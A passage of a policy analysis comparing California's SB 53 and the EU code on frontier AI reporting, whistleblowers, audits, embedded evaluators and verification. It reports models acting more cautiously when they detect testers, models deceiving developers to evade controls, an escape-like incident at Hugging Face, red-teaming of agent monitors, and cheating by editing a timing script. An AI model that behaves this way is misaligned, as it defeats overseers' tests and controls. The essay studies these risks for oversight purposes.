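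Verification is the weaker half of the approach so far. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The fine alone gives a company little reason to comply, though concern for its reputation may.

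### Reports on new models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, when releasing it. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a model. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or how much detail to give, so a company could comply with a short, vague summary.

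The EU code makes it harder for developers to be vague. A developer must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, which officials can check later. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A reader might notice, for example, that a model failed a task because its tools were broken and not because it lacked the ability. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report every six months.

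Officials see the full EU report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, but the public may see much less. California's approach reaches more people but gives them less information than the full EU report contains.

### Reports on internal use

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. This requirement is unusual because it covers models the public may not know exist.

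The EU code has only a partial equivalent. The model report is due when a model reaches the market, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without filing one. The report must describe how the company uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. This gives the AI Office some warning about the next generation of models.

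A summary of a risk assessment is useful only if the assessment was done early enough. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess these risks, but lets them decide when to do so.

### Incidents and near misses

California's law failed its first prominent test, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet the threshold for a compulsory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

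The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It also covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under this definition, if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report it until somebody got hurt, by which time the report would do little to prevent harm.

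The EU code comes closer to an early warning system. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights or the model copying itself to outside systems. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must also analyse the cause, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

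The code also covers near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Signatories must include relevant patterns of near misses in their reports on serious incidents, and may have to update a model report after a near miss. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten companies has one serious incident and 20 near misses every ten years. Each company would see two near misses a year, while an office that collected reports from all ten would see 20, enough to notice a recurring fault.

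*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against California's bill, asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test models. In November the state proposed expanding incident reporting, along with independent testing and powers to shut models down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to act on these recommendations.

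A lower threshold, however, could produce more reports than a small office can handle. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. If every developer reported on this scale, the office would struggle to pick out the few cases that pointed to catastrophe. A sensible compromise is to require fast, detailed reports on thefts, escapes and attacks on outsiders, and brief periodic reports on less serious failures.

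### Protecting whistleblowers

Every report described so far depends on a company's managers to send it. Protected channels for whistleblowers are valuable because they still work when the managers are the problem, for example if a company's leaders planned to use a model to seize power.

SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the whistleblower every month. Directors see the reports each quarter, except for any director accused in one. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same without the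 report.

However, covered employees are only those whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility. Kodama and Chen point out that other staff have some protection, because any employee based in California can report a violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. The gap affects, for example, an engineer on a training team who sees a serious danger but no violation of the law.

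A recent case suggests another gap in SB 53's protections. Duball reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One was the company's contact for two outside groups involved in reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The information may not have concerned a catastrophic risk, but even if it had, SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to private evaluators.

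The European code counts not retaliating against whistleblowers as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Kodama and Chen write that, from August 2026, staff whose contracts fall under EU law would have enforceable protection when they report violations of the AI Act. A company's conduct matters as much as its policy. Future of Life Institute reviewers thought that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

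Whistleblower protection is one of the easiest disclosure practices for a company to adopt alone, because it takes few resources and gives rivals no advantage. A mistaken or malicious report could waste time or expose a secret, but sending reports to a few trusted recipients limits these risks.

### Grading companies on what they disclose

The Future of Life Institute's index shows how outsiders can use the information that companies already publish. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. It used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. They used fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, and each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within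 each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
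| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The top three companies got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They are better at describing their safety work than at showing that it would be enough. The reviewers also found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

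The grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after missing the C+ cutoff by 0.02 points, and Google DeepMind cleared the C cutoff by 0.01 points. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether gaps like these are smaller than the disagreements among reviewers.

A scorecard can measure only what companies reveal. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims, and that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. It doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their weights, one of the practices most likely to reduce catastrophic risk, because they rarely disclose this. The scorecard's evidence also predates the incidents of July 2026, which revealed more about OpenAI's containment than its documents had.

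Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. The information-sharing domain records whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could be very open about its risks and still score badly on both. The index is therefore most useful for comparing published policies and spotting changes in them, and much less reliable for judging which company is most likely to cause a catastrophe.

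### Why information helps when the future is uncertain

Information has an advantage that most practices lack, because it helps people choose between measures that suit only some futures. In the earlier worked example, a pause removed 6 points of risk in the fast scenario and added 1, 2 and 5 points in the others. Suppose a government could order that pause, and a company's reports would reveal whether the fast scenario had begun. The government would then order the pause only when it helped. If the fast scenario has probability p and the other three share the rest equally, the reports are worth

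6p − max(0, 6p − 8(1 − p)/3).

The first term is the expected benefit of pausing only in the fast scenario. The second is the best the government could do without the reports, by either always pausing or never pausing. The reports are worth 1.2 points to someone who puts p at 20% and about 1.5 to someone who puts it at 45%. These two people disagree about whether to pause now, but both should want the reports.

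The value of the reports depends heavily on their quality, though. If they revealed the fast scenario only half the time, without false alarms, they would be worth 0.6 points to the first person and about 0.1 to the second. The second person would gain little because they would have paused anyway.

In the fast scenario, reports on internal use matter most. An advance made just after one summary might go unreported for three months, and by then one generation of models could have built another. Companies should therefore also report as soon as a model shows a large jump in ability or begins to automate much of their research.

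People have the most time to learn from incidents in the gradual scenario. Each report can add to what they have learned, though no single report is likely to avert a catastrophe.

Disclosure is most easily lost in the state-directed scenario. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A government project would probably also classify much of what companies now publish. Reports published before the takeover would still help legislators understand what the government had taken over and what could go wrong with it.

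In the **diffused scenario**, the careless and hostile users who matter most won't file reports. The strictest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with large revenues, though the state's legislature has acknowledged that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. But defenders can still learn from the leading companies' reports about abilities that cheaper models will soon have. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, which may reveal some that no developer would report.

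### The costs of disclosure

The calculation above assumes that only the government learns from the reports. In practice, others may learn from them too, and some could use the information to do harm.

*Dangerous details can leak.* A full account of how a model was tested on biological weapons might help someone build one, and a description of a model's escape might show others how to repeat it. SB 53 allows companies to redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Companies can usually publish how dangerous a model is without publishing the dangerous details. A confidential report can include more, but a collection of such reports would be an attractive target for spies, since the EU's model reports, for example, may describe new architectures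 that make training much more efficient. In California, only staff with a specific need to know can see reports on companies' internal use of models. Governments that collect confidential reports should protect them about as well as the companies protect the originals.

*Rivals can learn how advanced the leader's AI is.* A company that announces it has nearly automated AI research might prompt competitors to take more risks, or a foreign government to sabotage it. But secrecy could also make rivals assume the worst, so disclosure wouldn't necessarily speed up a race. The danger is small for a model that customers can already use, since rivals can test it themselves. It is much greater for an unreleased model, which is a good reason to report on internal use confidentially.

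*Companies may write less down.* California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation that began after the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers at other companies might respond by advising staff not to put their worries in writing. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline also starts when a developer discovers an incident, which gives developers a slight incentive not to look for one. Keeping reports confidential from the public doesn't solve this problem, because the state that receives them may also be the one that sues.

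The best reply is to require record-keeping in its own right. The EU code requires signatories to keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal notes that the Commission expects companies to track relevant information before an incident happens. The firm adds that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but is unsure whether this principle will hold in practice. Regulators could strengthen it by treating companies that report promptly more leniently than those that conceal incidents.

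*Reports can become a formality.* Staff may fill in forms that nobody reads, and a company that must obey its own published framework has a reason to promise very little. This is the most serious objection to SB 53 as it stands, because the law sets few standards for what a framework must achieve. Requiring raw samples and testable claims, as the EU does, helps somewhat. Public reports are less prone to this problem than confidential ones, because journalists, researchers and competitors can point out when a document is empty, while the officials who read confidential reports may be too few or too busy to notice.

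Larger companies may also find these costs easier to bear. Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who warned that competitors might lack the resources for the monitoring OpenAI requested. Detecting incidents can cost much more than reporting known ones. California partly addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

### What to publish and what to report in confidence

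A company can publish its safety framework, the results of its risk assessments and an account of each serious incident once it has fixed the fault. Publishing these helps many people and reveals little that a rival or terrorist could use. The company should report unreleased models' capabilities, unfixed flaws and detailed evidence from dangerous tests to a government body that can protect the information.

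Another weakness of confidential reports is that they inform the government but not the people who are supposed to hold it to account. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will anonymise and combine the cases, so readers won't know which company had which problem. If officials ignored a warning, the public might never find out. In the state-directed scenario, the officials receiving the reports might be the ones seeking control of the technology.

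Sending the same report to more than one body reduces this danger. SB 53 allows but does not require California's attorney general and emergency office to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. A developer could also commit to publishing each confidential report after a delay, with only the dangerous details removed. A six-month delay might protect a company's lead in the gradual scenario and still leave time to act. In the fast scenario it would be far too long, so someone outside the company would need to see the original at once.

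## Making safety claims checkable by outsiders

A company can publish a safety claim, or report it in confidence, without giving anyone a way to test it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed. In summarizing the results, Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

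METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because newer evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields. Anthropic's claim was probably true, but the published case for it was weak. Few readers could have found the counting error without seeing the survey responses.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors, is the best-known early work on making developers' claims checkable. They argued that published principles weren't enough to earn trust, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a developer was following them. They called a claim verifiable if it was precise enough that it could be false and other people could examine the evidence for or against it. To make claims verifiable, they looked to institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as records of how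 a system was built) and hardware (such as secure chips).

Many safety claims are still too imprecise for outsiders to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still learn little about whether the model is safe.

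Developers can make their safety claims easier to check by making them more specific. For example, "We monitor our AI agents closely" is hard to check, but an outsider could test "Our monitor covers every internal agent and catches at least 90% of planted sabotage attempts" by planting some.

The main ways of checking claims differ in what the checker sees and how someone could fool it:

| Mechanism | What the checker sees | How it can fail | Status in late 2026 |
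|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model tests | The model's answers and actions, sometimes its reasoning | The model behaves differently when it detects a test | In regular use |
| Audits of company practice | Documents, logs and staff | The company narrows the scope or selects the evidence | In use, without agreed standards |
| Internal audit | In principle, anything in the company | Managers put pressure on the auditors or ignore them | Standard in other industries, new to AI |
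| Safety cases | The company's whole argument and its evidence | The argument overlooks a danger | In early use |
| Training records | Sealed snapshots of a training run | The company trains another model off the record | Prototype |
| Hardware checks | What a sample of chips has been doing | The company has chips nobody knows about | Prototype |

### Testing the model

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups examined abilities such as hacking, deception and working alone on long tasks. Testers who see a model do something dangerous have shown that it can, but not seeing it is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because someone with more time or better tools might get the model to do it.

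A model can also adapt to whoever is testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, so this adaptation is harder to detect.

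Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models without ever giving a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

If dangerous models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 20% of them, the figure is about 8.2%. Testers who still believed the test caught 80% would underestimate the danger almost fourfold.

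External tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deceptive AI behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls as on its model.

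METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried to address both points by assessing four companies at a particular time rather than a model at release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. But the companies decided what unpublished information about them METR could disclose.

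### Auditing the company

An audit of practice checks whether a company does what it says. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk drew on internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can reveal that a safeguard exists only on paper, which no test of the model would show.

Auditors can also test safeguards by attacking them. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with the research group Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. This is some of the best evidence for outside checks, because a company that fixes such a flaw is safer even if nobody else reads the report.

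An audit is easy to weaken by limiting what it covers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also wants the audit team to include every role on the development team, so that someone can judge each part of the work, but few organisations could assemble such a team.

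Companies can do some of this checking with an internal audit function, a team that reports directly to the board on whether the company's controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them and of how the company makes decisions. Findings about models go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major release about every 110 days, so three new models could appear between annual audits. Findings about board oversight last longer and cost less to produce. A company also needs to audit the systems around its models, because testing a model doesn't show whether someone could steal its weights.

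A company's internal auditors can see secrets it would never show an outsider, but they are also its employees. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, with an internal head of audit and outside specialists. Such a team would help against careless managers, but it would help much less if the board itself were planning to misuse a model, because the auditors report to the board.

### Safety cases

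In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, and backs each step with evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to industries such as energy and transport. Regulators in these industries had mostly required companies to follow design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and 1980s suggested that this gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules had missed.

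The paper sketches a safety case for an AI model with four parts:

- **Objective:** the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million per year.
- **Argument:** the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries.
- **Evidence:** tests of dangerous abilities, reports from outside attackers and forecasts of how far better tools could improve the model.
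- **Scope:** the case expires once those tools have improved by more than a year's expected progress, or after substantial further training.

The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Gaps are easier to see in the developer's argument than in a long list of test results. If the evidence covers biological weapons but not hacking, for example, the argument is clearly incomplete.

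Experience can't confirm that the risk of catastrophe is below one in 10 million per year, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. Developers can therefore support the claim only by argument, and the argument gets harder to make as models improve. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it or that the model wouldn't try, and researchers don't yet know how to establish either reliably.

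Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly think they do. Critics say safety cases create false confidence because a good one is very difficult to write or review. For now, they are probably more useful for exposing weak reasoning than for proving that a model is safe.

### Checks that a rival could trust

Everything above depends on the company's cooperation and the reviewer's honesty. A competing company might accept that, but a hostile government probably wouldn't. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that is hard to fake.

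A tamper-evident training record could let outsiders check how a model was trained. The developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights, along with the data and settings it has used since the previous one. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each snapshot, which would change if anyone altered the file, and gives the fingerprints to an outside checker as training proceeds. The checker later picks a few intervals at random, reruns the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and compares the result with the next snapshot. The two should be close but won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently on each run. Rerunning 1% of a $500 million training run would cost about $5 million.

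A successful check is good evidence that the recorded data and methods produced the model. It doesn't show that the data were harmless, and it can't reveal a second model that the company trained elsewhere.

Checks on computing hardware are meant to find that second model. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that AI chips should occasionally log fingerprints of the weights they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that permitted training runs explained the logs. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 1,000 is

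1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The calculation fails if the company has chips that inspectors don't know about, so someone would have to track chips from the factory onwards. The owner might also tamper with the logs. A government would worry that a rival's chips or inspection equipment could be spying on it. Satellite images and electricity use are harder to fake, but they show that a large data centre is running and almost nothing about what it is computing.

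Confidential computing is a starting point, because its chips can already prove to an outsider which software they are running. Researchers have also tested the use of training records on small models. But no frontier developer appears to have had a full-scale training run verified this way, let alone by a rival.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most important development of 2026 was that companies agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed embedded evaluators as the way to verify it. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". By mid-November both companies had announced arrangements with very different terms.

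Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic gives other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, less access and narrower publication rights.

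OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators, each with its own subject.

| Arrangement | Main subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk across the company | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether staff would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what employees say |
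| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
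| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Researchers embedded with OpenAI's staff | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and their investigations valuable, but concludes that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

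The limits on talking to staff are a particular concern. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something to report might well stay silent, especially after OpenAI fired three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with evaluators.

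OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. The pilots are a reasonable start if that assessment happens, but their terms would be a poor model for the industry if they became permanent.

### Who can redact, who can delay and who pays

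The first report under Anthropic's arrangement shows how much redaction matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which bears on whether the fast scenario has begun. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

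That is a legitimate aim, and publishing the details might have sped up the race. However, METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR has less reason to play down the risk, but readers still can't check the claim themselves.

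METR did have the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to Apollo's work with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce will publicly list the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group with authority over the company will see them.

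Delays can be justified too. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers who find software flaws commonly give companies 90 days to fix them. A fixed limit like that protects the public better than a right to ask for more time, although even 90 days could be too long in the fast scenario.

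Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, only computing power, equipment and workspace. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can more easily risk displeasing a company. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

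### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed voluntary commitments with President Trump that included outside audits. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce them.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review its compliance.

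The auditors have no deadline, and they might start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Each company will set its own standards. A company that wanted an easy audit could write undemanding standards and choose a lenient auditor.

The commitments still have some value. They cover Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which haven't announced anything like Anthropic's arrangement with METR, and they set a date for each company that journalists and legislators can hold it to. How much the commitments reduce risk will depend on details the companies haven't yet settled, including what the auditors can see and publish.

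### Verification in the four scenarios

In the fast scenario, embedded evaluators are the most useful of these mechanisms because the most dangerous models may never reach the public. They could notice that AI had begun to automate a company's research, or that staff were overriding safeguards to save time. Transluce's agreement not to publish results on internal-only models would seriously limit their usefulness. A six-week study could also be out of date by the time it was published, so evaluators would need permanent access and a quick way to warn a government.

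In the gradual scenario, developers and auditors have time to learn from each other. Auditors can see which findings predicted real failures, and insurers or large customers may start to insist on good audits. Internal audit suits this scenario because it is cheap and runs on a yearly cycle.

A government that took over AI development might exclude private evaluators. Its own inspectors could replace them, but foreign rivals wouldn't believe their findings. Hardware checks and training records would then be far more valuable than they are today. They might also reassure a trailing state that was tempted to attack, without giving it a copy of the model.

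Verification helps least in the diffused scenario, since a terrorist group won't agree to be audited. Hardware checks might detect a large training run, but they would probably miss people running a copied model. Testing widely available models would still help defenders decide what to prepare for.

None of this seems likely to do serious harm in any of the four scenarios. Much of it is useful to a company acting alone, but hardware verification between rivals achieves very little until more than one side takes part.

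### Why start before anyone needs it

Rivals rarely accept limits that they can't check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them. An agreement to slow AI development would face the same problem, and governments might have only months to negotiate one.

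Building the means of verification takes much longer. Companies keep chips for several years, so a logging feature finished in 2027 might not be in most of the world's AI chips until the 2030s. Auditors need training, and evaluators need time to find out which kinds of access matter. Disputes over redaction are also easier to settle now than during an emergency.

The main argument for waiting is that early rules could entrench weak practices. If six-week pilots and pre-approved interviews became the official standard, companies would have little reason to offer more. It is better to standardise disclosure of evaluation conditions first. Transluce will document its terms using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which lets readers compare arrangements without requiring every evaluation to follow the same format.

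### Capture

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding evaluators is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

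METR's review of the February report is some evidence against this, because METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But METR agreed with the company's conclusion, so the review doesn't show what would happen if METR wanted to stop a valuable product. The bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison work for a regulator with legal powers, and METR has none.

Companies can reduce the risk of capture by using several evaluators, rotating the evaluators' staff, and requiring a cooling-off period before those staff can take a job at the company. OpenAI's rules include a cooling-off period. Only a law or a binding contract can prevent a company from revoking evaluators' access at will. Until one is in place, embedded evaluators are better at finding mistakes for a company that wants to know about them than at restraining a company that would rather not know.

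### Security exposure

Letting outsiders inspect a frontier model can also give attackers a way to steal it. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

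This is a good reason to have evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Six more people with access add little risk at a company with thousands of employees, if they go through the same vetting. The risk grows if a dozen evaluators each keep copies of sensitive files. Hardware checks might eventually reduce it, because an inspector could confirm some facts about a training run without seeing the weights.

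### False assurance

The most serious objection is that a weak audit could do more harm than none. If an outsider's approval reassures a company, its customers and a government, they may drop precautions that reduced risk more than the audit does. A test that catches only 20% of dangerous models barely changes the risk, as the earlier calculation shows, but it can make people feel much safer.

The best protection is for evaluators to report what they couldn't check as prominently as what they found. Developers should also keep their other safeguards when an audit goes well, and occasionally plant a known fault to test whether the auditors find it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other experts can't repeat an assessment that depends on secret evidence, so companies should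 release as much of that evidence as they safely can, even if that takes months.

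## Investing in safety research

Methods for judging whether a model is safe are still weak, which limits what outside evaluators can find. Research can improve these methods, but a developer has to choose its projects without knowing what kind of AI it will need to make safe. Some of today's best methods depend on features that future models may not have.

### Four kinds of research and what they assume

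*Measuring dangerous capabilities* means finding out what harm a model could do or help someone else do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This research assumes that testers can draw out everything a model can do, even if it deliberately underperforms.

*Understanding model internals* means working out how a model reaches its answers from the numbers it computes along the way. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that accompany behaviours such as deception, and train a simple detector to recognise them. They can test the detector on a model they deliberately trained to deceive, since they already know what it should find. They have to assume that people will still be able to decode the internals of future models, and that deception that arises by accident produces patterns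 similar to those of deception trained in on purpose.

*Training models to behave as intended* ranges from choosing examples of good answers to designing rewards. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, from Google DeepMind, credits much of Gemini's safety to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In one test, the model had to speed up a program without editing the script that timed it, and an automated grader recorded how often it cheated. This kind of research assumes that good behaviour in training carries over to very different situations.

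*Keeping reasoning readable* makes use of the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they act. A person or another AI can check these steps for signs of trouble. This works only if models need to write their reasoning down and if what they write reflects how they reach their decisions.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, finds that current oversight methods largely work well on today's models but that their foundations are likely to erode. It identifies more than twenty ways this could happen, some of which developers might not notice because they don't routinely track many of the features involved.

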